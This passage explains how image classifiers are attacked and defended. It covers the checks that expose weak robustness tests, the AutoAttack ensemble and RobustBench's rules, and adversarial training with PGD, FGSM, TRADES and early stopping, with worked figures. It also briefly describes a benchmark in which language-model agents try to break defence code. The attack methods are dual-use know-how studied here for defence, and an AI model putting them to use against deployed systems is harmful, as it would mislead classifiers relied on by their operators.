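Adding a defence to adversarial training sometimes lowered accuracy under attack. With ME-Net added, the network's accuracy was 32%, compared with 40% or more with adversarial training alone. Tramèr and colleagues suspect that the attack used during training was too weak to find the worst images for the combined system, so the network never learned to classify them correctly.

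Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defences for variety rather than at random, so their success against all thirteen does not show how often defences fail in general. Not every defence was useless. The network inside a version of ME-Net without adversarial training kept at least 10% accuracy under their attacks, more than they expected from ordinary training. The designers of twelve of the defences acknowledged that the attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth did not reply.

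### Checks that expose a weak attack

How could a reader have spotted the weak tests without repeating them? The checklist of Carlini and colleagues relies largely on comparisons whose outcome is predictable if the attack works properly:

- An attack with many steps should succeed more often than one with a single step.
- A larger budget should never help the defender, and with very large changes accuracy should fall to the level of guessing.
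- A white-box attack should beat black-box attacks, transferred images and random noise, on almost every single image as well as on average.
- Doubling the number of steps should not produce more successes.
- The attack should succeed once the tester removes the defence, or fixes its random choices to one value.

An attacker with full access to the model can do everything an outsider can, so a white-box attack should succeed at least as often as a black-box one. If the black-box attack does better, the white-box attack is faulty and the reported robust accuracy is too high. A common cause is gradient masking, in which a defence makes gradients useless to the attacker without removing the adversarial examples.

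The error-correcting defence failed the comparison of budgets. Its paper reported nearly 40% accuracy at a budget of 0.5, but an attacker with that budget can turn every image into the same grey square, which limits any ten-class model to about 10%. The paper also cited its falling accuracy curve as evidence that the defence did not mask gradients.

Carlini and colleagues also ask for an exact statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do, together with the clean accuracy, the code and the trained weights. They warn against following their checks mechanically, because a useless defence could pass every one, while the adversarially trained model of Mądry and colleagues, one of the strongest at the time, had not gone through all of them. Some researchers still skip basic checks. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) re-examines a defence called Sabre, which failed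 once a single line of code was corrected. Sabre's original test included no adaptive attack, and showed higher accuracy under 100 steps of PGD than under one step of FGSM. It also reported 30% accuracy for standard adversarial training at a budget where the true figure is above 90%, which made Sabre look better.

### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein (2020) found in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* that researchers who tried to follow the checklist could still test their defences incorrectly. Croce and Hein blamed the need to tune attacks by hand for every new defence, and proposed AutoAttack, which runs four attacks with the same settings on every model.

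Two of the four attacks are forms of Auto-PGD (APGD), a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically. It begins with large steps to explore the permitted changes. At set points, it checks whether the loss has been rising, and if progress has stalled, it halves the step size and returns to the best image so far. The two forms try to raise different losses.

Attacks that follow the gradient of the cross-entropy loss can fail when the network's scores are far apart. Suppose a network gives three classes the scores 10, 7 and 4, and the first class is correct. Softmax turns the top score into a probability of about 95%. Multiplying all the scores by 100 leaves the labels unchanged, but the probability is now so close to 100% that the computer rounds it to 1. The gradient then becomes zero, so it no longer gives the attack a direction in which to change the image.

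The other form therefore uses the difference of logits ratio (logits are the scores before softmax):

DLR = −(score of correct class − highest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score).

In the example, the loss is −(10 − 7)/(10 − 4) = −0.5. After the multiplication it is −300/600, which is still −0.5. The loss becomes positive only when a wrong class has the highest score. AutoAttack uses a variant that targets nine wrong classes in turn.

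The third attack, FAB (fast adaptive boundary), looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong label, and succeeds if that change fits within the budget. The fourth, Square Attack, is a black-box method that tries random changes and keeps those that help. It needs only the model's scores, so masking the gradient does not affect it.

AutoAttack runs the four in sequence, each on the images that have survived so far. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if all four fail on it. The combined figure can therefore be lower than any of the individual ones, as it is for these four CIFAR-10 models that Croce and Hein tested:

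| Model | Clean | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% | 47.04% |
| Neural level sets | 81.30% | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% | 43.17% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 92.80% | 59.09% | 33.61% | 31.19% | 64.22% | 29.35% | 58.6% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 79.28% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 52.4% |

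The level-set model would have seemed almost immune to attacks that used only cross-entropy loss, because of the scale of its scores. Dividing the scores by a constant made ordinary PGD much more effective. Square Attack worked best against k-Winners-Take-All, while FAB had no effect on it.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models without random components, most of them on CIFAR-10 or MNIST. For 48 of them, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported, by more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. The remaining model, whose designers had attacked every image from 180 starting points, differed by 0.03 points. These corrections change which defences look best. One training method had a published robust accuracy of 68.7%, which is a recovered share of 72.5% measured against RobustBench's undefended model. Under AutoAttack, its robust accuracy is 36.45%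 and its recovered share is 38.5%, lower than the 46.5% share for the older model of Mądry and colleagues.

AutoAttack computes new adversarial images for every model, so it is a far more informative test than a fixed set of attack images. It still isn't fully adaptive, because nobody has studied the defence and adapted the procedure to it. Croce and Hein recommend it as a minimum test for any new defence.

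### RobustBench's rules and its second column

RobustBench, which Bunzel calls the most widely used benchmark of its kind, limits its tables to defences that AutoAttack can test fairly. According to Croce and colleagues, it excludes models that have zero gradients nearly everywhere, make random choices when classifying an image, or solve an optimisation problem each time they classify one. Defences that break these rules and have no proof of robustness often just obstruct gradient-based attacks, and testing them properly takes an attack designed for each. The rules keep the ranking meaningful but leave out whole families of defences, including many that clean the image first, so a defence's absence from the leaderboard is not evidence for or against it.

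New entries also need a public paper and trained weights that are shared at least with the organisers, who run AutoAttack themselves. The ℓ∞ perturbation budget is the same for every entry, at 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 4/255 for ImageNet. AutoAttack issues a warning if Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks have finished, because a black-box attack should rarely succeed where those attacks have failed.

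The organisers also accept outside attacks, and rank the models by the lowest accuracy reported, which they call the "best known" robust accuracy. In the CIFAR-10 table of April 2026, this figure is lower than the AutoAttack result for 16 of the 98 defended models, and for 12 of those the difference is less than half a percentage point. The two figures are the same for most models, although this may sometimes be because nobody has tried an attack tailored to the model.

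MeanSparse, a component added after training to thin out a network's internal signals, seemed to make two networks more robust, but attacks designed for it cancelled the whole benefit. Adding it to the model of Bartoldson and colleagues raised robust accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28% under AutoAttack. When the attacker used APGD with a substitute gradient for the new component, accuracy fell to 73.10%, slightly below that of the unmodified model. MeanSparse also raised another network's accuracy from 71.07% to 72.08% under AutoAttack, but a similar attack reduced it to 68.94%.

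The other case is a stable neural ODE, which passes a network's internal signals through a differential equation. The original network has 66.56% robust accuracy. Adding the ODE appeared to raise this by almost five points, to 71.28% under AutoAttack. Images made by running APGD on the original network were then tested on the modified one. Together with AutoAttack's own successes, they reduced accuracy to 64.20%, more than two points below the original network's. The recovered share falls from 75.2% to 67.7%. A fixed attack set can therefore still be a useful addition to an attack on the defended system, especially when the defence has made its own gradients less informative.

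| Defence | Original network | With the addition, AutoAttack | With the addition, best known |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse on Bartoldson and colleagues' model | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse on a second network | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Stable neural ODE | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

The 0.61-point loss in the first row is too small to show that MeanSparse does harm, but the gain of 1.57 points has gone.

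### How much of the testing can be automated

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", since no single strategy would have beaten all thirteen defences. There is still a strong practical reason to try to automate them, because few papers re-test existing defences. In 2019 Carlini and colleagues estimated that only one paper set out to do so for every ten that proposed defences.

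Some later work improves the selection of standard attacks. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) replaces AutoAttack's hand-picked sequence with one that a program assembles from similar parts. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evaluating the Evaluators* that many tests rely on unverified implementations and unequal amounts of computation. Their AttackBench ranks implementations of gradient-based attacks under identical conditions. AutoAttack remains common. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) uses it on 1,024 images per model and attributes its popularity to its fixed settings and varied attacks.

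None of these tools can identify a defence's weaknesses from the paper describing it. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether large language models can do this part of the work. In the benchmark, an AI agent receives the code of a defence and has to break it. One agent broke 75% of the defences written as exercises, but only 13% of those from real research code. A stronger language model broke more of the real defences (21%) but fewer of the exercises (54%).

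Real research code seems to be a large part of the difficulty. Human testers struggle with it too. The team that re-examined the defences from one 2018 conference spent five times as long rebuilding them as attacking them. An agent's failure is therefore weak evidence about a defence's strength, since the agent may never have got the code to run properly. The success rates also date from early 2025, and language models have improved a great deal since then, so the rates are better treated as a low starting point than as a measure of what current models can do. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) still cites the same four percentages as the state of the evidence.

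Auto-ART is an open-source program with more than 50 attacks. It first runs two quick diagnostics, one to look for gradient masking and one to estimate robustness without attacking the model, and then selects which of the slower attacks to use. Talluri reports that 92% of its warnings about gradient masking were correct. The robustness estimate is about 30 times faster than an attack. Its ranking of CIFAR-10 models has a Kendall correlation of at least 0.81 with AutoAttack's, so the two put about nine out of ten pairs of models in the same order.

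These are the developer's own results, and the research behind the quick estimate covered only convolutional networks. Agreement with AutoAttack is also a limited standard. An estimate that matched AutoAttack perfectly would have ranked MeanSparse above the model it was built on, and Talluri cites a newer attack that outperformed AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. A quick estimate can help a tester decide which defences to examine first, but a person still has to work out how to attack them.

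## Adversarial training step by step

Most of the defences in those re-tests lost much of their claimed accuracy, but the CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues lost only three percentage points under AutoAttack. They trained an ordinary network on adversarial examples with their correct labels, a method known as adversarial training, and added no component to detect or clean attacked images. Szegedy and colleagues had tried this method in 2013, but their attack was too slow for large experiments. The faster FGSM attack made it practical a year later.

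### The min–max objective

Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that give the lowest average loss on the training images. Mądry and colleagues replaced the loss on each image with the highest loss that an attacker could cause within the budget:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ), y) ].

Here f is the network with weights θ, and E is the average over all pairs of an image x and its label y. In the inner maximisation, the attacker tries to find the change δ that raises the loss most, and in the outer minimisation, the trainer tries to choose weights that keep even this highest loss low. The statistician Abraham Wald studied problems of this form in the 1930s and 1940s.

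For a two-class linear classifier, the inner maximum has an exact formula. The loss is log(1 + e^(−m)), where the margin m is the score in favour of the correct class. An attacker can reduce the margin by at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights. In the earlier example of a CIFAR-sized image, this maximum reduction was 0.96, so an image with a margin of 2 has an ordinary loss of 0.13 and a worst-case loss of 0.30. Adversarial training minimises the worst-case loss, which favours smaller weights, but Goodfellow and colleagues point out that this effect can fade once the margins are large enough.

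If the worst-case loss on an image is below 0.69, the correct class has a probability above 50% for every permitted change, so no attack within the budget can change the predicted label. But computing the exact maximum loss during training is impractical for a deep network. Training instead uses the highest loss that PGD finds, which may be lower than the true maximum, so a small training loss is good evidence of robustness but not proof.

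### The algorithm

PGD training repeats these steps:

1. Draw a batch of training images with their labels, for example 128 of them.
2. Attack each image with PGD, using the network's current weights and keeping them fixed.
3. Compute the loss on the attacked images with their original labels, and its gradient with respect to the weights.
4. Move the weights a small step in the direction that lowers this loss.
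5. Throw the attacked images away and draw the next batch.

An epoch is one pass through the whole training set, and training usually takes dozens or hundreds of epochs. In each epoch, the trainer attacks every image again from a new random starting point, and the model's weights have changed since the previous attack. Mądry and colleagues therefore saw no benefit in restarting PGD several times within a batch.

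### Why the gradient at the worst case may be used

Step 3 treats the attacked image like any other training image, but the worst-case change to the image depends on the weights. The gradient might therefore have to include the effect of the weights on that change.

Under Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, it doesn't. Write g(θ, δ) for the loss after a change δ, and φ(θ) for its maximum over all permitted changes. Suppose that the set of permitted changes is closed and bounded, and that the gradient of g with respect to θ exists and varies continuously. If a single change δ* gives the maximum, then

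∇φ(θ) = ∇θ g(θ, δ*), with δ* held fixed.

For example, let g = 2θδ − δ², with δ between −10 and 10. At θ = 3, g has its maximum of 9 at δ = 3. If θ rises to 3.1 and δ stays at 3, g becomes 9.60. If δ also moves to its new best value of 3.1, g becomes 9.61. Moving δ adds only 0.01 of the 0.61 increase, and this part shrinks much faster than the step in θ, so it contributes nothing to the slope of the maximum with respect to θ.

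Image classifiers don't quite meet the theorem's conditions. Many contain ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, so the slope jumps at zero. Mądry and colleagues argue that training will practically never land exactly on such a point.

A more serious gap is that PGD finds a local maximum, which may not be the highest. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) concedes that the theorem "does not strictly apply" for this reason. Mądry and colleagues argue that the point PGD finds is at least the worst within some smaller region, so the update still lowers the loss for that particular adversarial example. But the update can fail to do so if the attack gets stuck. In an example from *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023), the attacker has to maximise max(x′, 0)² for x′ between −1 and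 1. The maximum is at x′ = 1, but the function is flat for all negative x′, so an attack that starts there has no slope to follow. The gradient for the weights is also zero, so training makes no progress.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee that a training step will lower the worst-case loss when several changes to an image are equally damaging. Mądry and colleagues concluded that a step based on any one of these changes lowers it, but *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) summarises the objection that such a step can raise it. Suppose a model has two weights, and an image has two equally damaging versions, A and B. Raising the first weight by one unit raises the loss on A by 3 and lowers the loss on B by 1. Raising the second weight by one unit raises both losses by 1. A trainer who sees only A lowers the first weight by 3 units and the second by 1. The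 loss on A falls by 10, but the loss on B, and so the worst-case loss, rises by 2. Lowering only the second weight would have reduced both losses.

The theorem therefore makes the method plausible but does not prove that it works. The main evidence comes from Mądry and colleagues' experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, in which the loss on freshly attacked training images fell steadily.

### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

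For MNIST, Mądry and colleagues used a small convolutional network and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, with 40 PGD steps of 0.01 during training. Without adversarial training, the network labelled 99.2% of unaltered test digits correctly and 6.4% under FGSM. For CIFAR-10 they used a wide residual network and the seven-step attack described earlier. These are the accuracies of the adversarially trained networks:

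| Attack | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD, as many steps as in training | 93.2% | 50.0% |
| Strongest PGD attack tested | 89.3% (100 steps, 20 restarts) | 45.8% (20 steps) |
| PGD images made on a separately trained copy | 96.0% | 64.2% |

On CIFAR-10, adversarial training recovered (45.8 − 3.5)/(95.2 − 3.5), or 46%, of the accuracy that the undefended network lost under attack. Outside researchers then attacked the adversarially trained MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. According to *Is PGD-Adversarial Training Necessary?* (2018), the best attacks about a year later had reduced accuracy to 88.79% on MNIST and 44.71% on CIFAR-10, a loss of roughly one percentage point or less on each.

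The MNIST result is much better partly because simple thresholding helps to defend the digits. Mądry and colleagues inspected the trained network and found that its first layer used only three of its 32 filters, and that each of these compared single pixels with a threshold. An attack can raise a background pixel from 0 to at most 0.3, so a threshold above 0.3 removes the change completely. Photographs have no such clear gap between background and foreground pixel values. When the researchers built these features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, PGD fooled it on every test image.

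Network size also mattered. A narrower version of the CIFAR-10 network reached 79.4% accuracy on clean images and 43.7% under a 20-step PGD attack. The smallest MNIST networks could learn to classify clean digits, but when trained against PGD they gave every digit the same label.

### Mixing clean and attacked images

Goodfellow and colleagues had used a different objective in 2014. Their loss was a weighted sum of the loss on the clean image and the loss on its FGSM version:

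α·L(x, y) + (1 − α)·L(x + ε·sign(∇ₓL), y), with α = 0.5.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" also computed new adversarial examples for the current weights at each step. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, this cut the network's error under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same maximum size left the error at 86% to 90%. Error on clean images fell slightly, from 0.94% to 0.84%, and then to an average of 0.78% with a larger network and early stopping based on error on attacked validation images.

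A network can lower the mixed loss by doing very well on clean images and only moderately well on attacked ones. The min–max objective uses only the permitted input with the highest loss, so the clean image counts only when it is that input. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) found that mixing clean and PGD images in equal parts worked better than the pure min–max objective and helped to preserve clean accuracy. This finding is weak evidence about robustness, because stronger attacks later defeated the paper's own defence.

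### Retraining on stored images

A cheaper approach is to attack the finished network once, store the altered images, and train again with them added to the training set. Thakur, Ding and Li (2020), in *Evaluating a Simple Retraining Strategy as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*, tried this on a CIFAR-10 network with 92.37% clean accuracy. They added 50,000 attacked images to the 50,000 originals. They then measured accuracy on attacked test images like those in the store, and finally ran the attack again on the retrained network:

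| Attack | Images fooled before retraining | Accuracy on attacked test images after retraining | Images fooled when the attack is rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 99% | 90.13% | 99% |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack | 100% | 90.80% | 99% |
| FGSM, ε = 0.07 | 92.82% | 90.24% | 44.72% |

(DeepFool repeatedly approximates the network as linear to find a small change that crosses into another class.)

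The middle column of figures suggests that retraining recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy. Accuracy is much lower in the last column because the attacker uses the retrained network's gradients. The stored images contain changes that caused errors with the old weights, and the network can learn to handle those changes without becoming less sensitive to changes in other directions. Retraining also alters the gradients, so the next attack shifts the pixels in directions that the stored images don't cover.

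The two 99% figures need careful interpretation because DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's attack look for the smallest change that works, and without a fixed budget they will eventually fool almost any network. It would be fairer to compare the size of the changes they needed before and after retraining. *Reinforcement Learning Platform for Adversarial Black-box Attacks with Custom Distortion Filters* (2025) measured this for its own attack on CIFAR-10 and Caltech-101, another set of photographs. After retraining, the attack needed more steps and a larger ℓ2 change, so retraining may still make attacks harder. The FGSM result is easier to interpret because that attack has a fixed budget. FGSM is a weak attack, but it still fooled the network on nearly half the images when rerun. A multi-step attack would probably have fooled it on more.

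More recently, *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (2026) compared stored and fresh adversarial images directly. It trained one logistic regression model on clean data plus ten stored PGD copies, and another on PGD examples made afresh during training. A new attack on each finished model, with a budget of 0.3, succeeded on 46.8% of examples against the first and 2.4% against the second. Balanced accuracy, which gives every class equal weight, was 29.6% for the first model and 71.9% for the second. A gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance, even though the figures for stored copies are averages without error margins. However, logistic regression is far simpler than an image network.

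Stored images can still be useful alongside fresh ones. In *MemLoss*, Mahdi, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on points in a plane and found that one epoch of PGD training could undo its resistance to the previous epoch's examples. Their method keeps examples from the last few epochs and adds a loss term for them, with more weight on those the network now gets wrong. They report better clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 while robustness remains strong. The method needs no extra attack steps, but the network has to process the older images as well.

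### Label leaking

Making fresh images with FGSM instead of PGD saves a lot of computation, but it can fail badly. Mądry and colleagues trained the same wide CIFAR-10 network in three ways, all tested at 8/255:

| Training images | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

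The network trained on FGSM images was more accurate on FGSM images than on clean ones, but its accuracy on PGD images was zero.

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, had seen the first of these oddities on ImageNet. After training on FGSM images, their network labelled 76.6% of clean images correctly and 88.7% of FGSM images at a budget of 8/255. They called the cause label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute the gradient and then changes the image in a simple, predictable way, so the network can learn to infer the label from the pattern of changes.

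The remedy is to attack without the correct label. Kurakin and colleagues took one step towards the class with the lowest predicted probability. Accuracy on the attacked images was 73.4%, below the clean accuracy of 77.3%, as it should be. Using the network's predicted label also avoids the leak, but training this way gave little robustness in their comparison. The leak also disappears with multi-step attacks, probably because their changes are more varied, so it doesn't distort a test with PGD.

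Stopping the leak didn't make the network robust. Kurakin and colleagues tested the network trained with the least-likely class against a multi-step version of the same attack. At 8/255 its accuracy was 3.0%, compared with 1.8% for an undefended network. Against a multi-step form of FGSM it scored 23.5%, slightly worse than the undefended network's 26.4%. Training on multi-step images didn't help, and they suggested that much larger networks might be necessary.

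### Catastrophic overfitting

The collapse under PGD is often sudden. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) found that a network trained with FGSM on CIFAR-10 could become reasonably robust and then lose all its accuracy under PGD within a couple of epochs, even on its training images. Meanwhile, its accuracy under FGSM rose. They named this catastrophic overfitting.

They found that the outcome depended on where the FGSM step started and how long it was. All four networks below trained on one-step images with a budget of 8/255, and the test was PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts:

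| Starting point | Step size | Clean accuracy | PGD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The unaltered image | 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| Random point within the budget | 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| Random point within the budget | 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| Random point within the budget | 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |

Wong and colleagues suspect that the collapse comes from a lack of variety in the training images. A step of 8 from the unaltered image moves almost every pixel value by exactly 8 units, up or down, so the network gets almost no training on intermediate changes such as 3 or 5. With a random start and a step of 10, a value ends between 2 and 8 units from the original. A step of 16 removes this variety, because the projection returns every value to exactly 8 units from the original, whatever the start. Consistent with this explanation, PGD attacks on collapsed networks tended to use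 intermediate changes, while attacks on networks that had not collapsed mostly pushed pixels to the limit.

An earlier attempt at random starts had failed in a similar way. It moved each pixel value by half the budget in a random direction and then took a step of half the budget, so the total change was either zero or the full budget. When Wong and colleagues repeated it on MNIST with ten random seeds, accuracy under PGD averaged 34.6%, with a standard deviation of 36 points. Their version averaged 86.2%, with a standard deviation of less than one point.

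The simplest safeguard against the collapse is to run a five-step PGD attack on one batch of training images at the end of each epoch and stop training if accuracy suddenly drops. With this check, the first and last networks in the table reached 38.86% and 40.38% accuracy under attack instead of collapsing, though their clean accuracy was only about 71%.

A random start delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. In longer training runs on CIFAR-10, *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) found that the random start moved the collapse from about epoch 20 to about epoch 70. The paper proposes starting each attack from earlier adversarial changes instead of random noise. Other researchers adjust the step size during training or add more noise, according to the survey in *SORA* (2026).

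Another remedy uses an early sign of the collapse. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that shortly beforehand, the attack step starts to lower the loss on a few images instead of raising it. Adding a penalty that discourages such images reportedly eliminates the collapse with almost no extra computation.

Researchers still disagree about what causes catastrophic overfitting. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) describes one-step training as still susceptible to it, and compares the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden pattern that triggers a learned response in a network. On this view, the network reacts more to the attack's pattern than to the picture, which is close to the explanation of label leaking. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the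 Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) instead attributes the collapse to drift in the weights. Because the remedies are only partial and the cause is disputed, it seems unwise to use one-step training without regularly checking the network with PGD.

### What an update costs

For each batch, ordinary training runs one forward pass through the network to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute the gradient. Each PGD step adds another forward and backward pass to find the gradient with respect to the image. An update with K attack steps therefore takes about K + 1 times as much computation as an ordinary one, or about eight times as much for seven steps. FGSM training, with K = 1, takes about twice as much.

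Timings by Wong and colleagues agree with this count. On CIFAR-10, an epoch took 104.9 seconds with seven-step PGD training, 25.4 seconds with FGSM training, and 13.1 seconds with a third method that uses one pair of passes per update. PGD training therefore took 8.0 times as long as the third method, and FGSM training took 1.9 times as long.

The third method is "free" adversarial training, from *Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019). One backward pass can produce the gradients for both the weights and the image, because the two calculations share most of their steps. Free training uses the weight gradients to update the weights and the image gradients to update the attack. It repeats each batch m times in a row so that the attack can build up, and divides the number of epochs by m to keep the total computation the same as in ordinary training. The drawback is that each change to the attack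 uses gradients from the previous weights, so the attack is always slightly out of date. *Defense That Attacks* (2025), a study of how attacks transfer from robust models, still trained its networks this way.

YOPO ("you only propagate once") keeps the many PGD steps but reduces the computation they need. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) explains that the altered image interacts directly only with the network's first layer. YOPO computes the gradient at that layer's output once and reuses it for several small steps, which avoids many passes through the full network.

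Wong and colleagues' "fast" training combines FGSM from a random start with two general ways of speeding up training: a learning rate that rises and then falls, and arithmetic with fewer digits. They applied the same accelerations to all three methods on CIFAR-10 and tested with the 50-step attack at 8/255:

| Method | Clean accuracy | PGD accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 7 steps | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 minutes |
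| Free, 8 repeats | 78.38% | 46.18% | 20.9 minutes |
| Fast, step size 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 minutes |

The PGD-trained network is 4.6 points more robust here than the fast-trained one, but it took between five and six times as long to train. Wong and colleagues describe fast training as being as effective as PGD training, and it does match the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues originally reported.

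Most of the speed-up came from the general accelerations and a smaller network rather than from the switch to FGSM. The original PGD training code took 4,966 minutes (almost 83 hours) on Wong and colleagues' hardware. With the accelerations, seven-step PGD reached 45% robust accuracy in 17.5 minutes, and fast training reached it in 6.3 minutes.

Fast training saved even more time over free training on ImageNet. At a perturbation budget of 2/255, fast training reached 43.4% accuracy under PGD in 12 hours, while free training reached 43.3% in 52 hours. At 4/255, free training was slightly more accurate under PGD (31.1% against 30.2%), and its accuracy on clean images was five percentage points higher.

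## How adversarial training was made stronger

Fast and free training reduced the computation needed for adversarial training, but the resulting networks were no more robust than the one Mądry and colleagues had published in 2017. Other researchers kept the multi-step attack and tried to train more robust networks with it. In RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table, the 2017 network has 44.04% robust accuracy at a perturbation budget of 8/255. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues reached 73.71% in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), which raised the recovered share from 46.5% to 77.8%.

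### Where the thirty points came from

These seven networks from RobustBench's table mark the main steps:

| Year | Network | Additional training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | WideResNet-34-10 | None | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | None | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | Real photographs | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | WideResNet-70-16 | 1 million generated | 88.54% | 64.20% |
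| 2021 | WideResNet-70-16 | 100 million generated | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 2023 | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million from a better generator | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million generated | 93.68% | 73.71% |

About 13.1 of the 29.7 points came without additional images. Another 13.6 came with generated images and no change in network size (57.14% to 70.69%). The last 3.0 came from a larger network, longer training, and more and better images.

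The second row also uses a larger network than the first, but size seems to matter little without extra images. The paper in the second row also reports 56.82% with a smaller WideResNet-34-20, and a method from 2022 reached 58.04% with the original WideResNet-34-10. No entry without additional images, real or generated, scores above 58.09%.

This split is approximate, because each team also changed other training details, which can change the result by several points. In *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) tried to reproduce a published WideResNet-70-16 trained with a million generated images. They checked their code and settings carefully, but got 59.92% where the original paper reported 63.58%. A gap of three or four points between two teams' networks is therefore weak evidence for any single cause.

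### TRADES: a separate term for robustness

The min–max objective uses only the attacked version of each image. TRADES, which Zhang, Yu and colleagues proposed in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019), uses both versions:

min over θ of E[ L(f(x), y) + β · max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of KL(f(x) ‖ f(x + δ)) ].

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image, which is low when the network gives the correct label a high probability. The second measures how far an attacker can move the network's output from its output on the clean image. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two sets of probabilities, the sum of pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ) over the classes. It is zero when the two sets are identical. β sets the weight of the second term.

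Suppose a network gives a clean picture of a frog a 90% probability of "frog" and 10% of "truck", and an attack changes these to 60% and 40%. The first term is −log 0.9, or 0.11. The divergence is 0.9 log(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.4), or 0.23. With β = 5, the second term contributes 1.13, so training mostly adjusts the weights to make the two outputs agree, even though the attack has not changed the predicted label.

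The attack in TRADES is PGD with this divergence in place of the cross-entropy. The divergence is at its minimum when δ = 0, so its gradient there is zero and the attack has to start from a random point. TRADES also needs a separate forward pass for the clean image, which adds about 8% to the computation for training with ten attack steps, according to Debenedetti and colleagues.

*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares TRADES with the min–max loss under the same training settings, and finds that TRADES improves robust accuracy by between one and three points. Under AutoAttack, a WideResNet-34-10 had 48.18% accuracy with the min–max loss and 49.33% with TRADES. The smaller ResNet-18 had 44.28% and 46.98%. The gap on the leaderboard is larger: the TRADES WideResNet-34-10 has 53.08% robust accuracy, nine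 points more than the 2017 network of the same architecture. Most of that difference probably has causes other than the loss.

Beyond a fairly low value, raising β can reduce clean accuracy without the expected gain in robustness. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) tried five values on a vision transformer, a network that divides the image into small patches and learns which ones to relate to each other. As β rose from 2 to 6, clean accuracy fell from 95.21% to 93.07%. Robust accuracy stayed between 70.69% and 71.31%, and was highest at β = 3.

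### Robust overfitting and early stopping

Engineers can usually continue ordinary training long after the network fits its training images without much loss of test accuracy. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) showed in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that in adversarial training, by contrast, robust accuracy on test images peaks soon after the engineer first lowers the learning rate (which sets the size of each weight update) and then declines, while robust accuracy on the training images keeps rising. They called this robust overfitting.

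In robust overfitting, the network becomes increasingly resistant to PGD on the training images, but what it learns applies less and less to new images. This differs from the catastrophic overfitting of one-step training, in which the network loses its resistance to PGD even on the training images.

The simplest remedy is early stopping:

1. Set aside some training images and never train on them.
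2. At regular intervals, attack these images with PGD and record the network's accuracy.
3. At the end, keep the weights that scored best, not the last ones.

Wu and colleagues describe one of the strongest recent training recipes, which sets aside 1,024 images and attacks them with 40 steps of PGD in every epoch to choose the weights. Choosing the weights by their accuracy on the test set would make the reported result too high.

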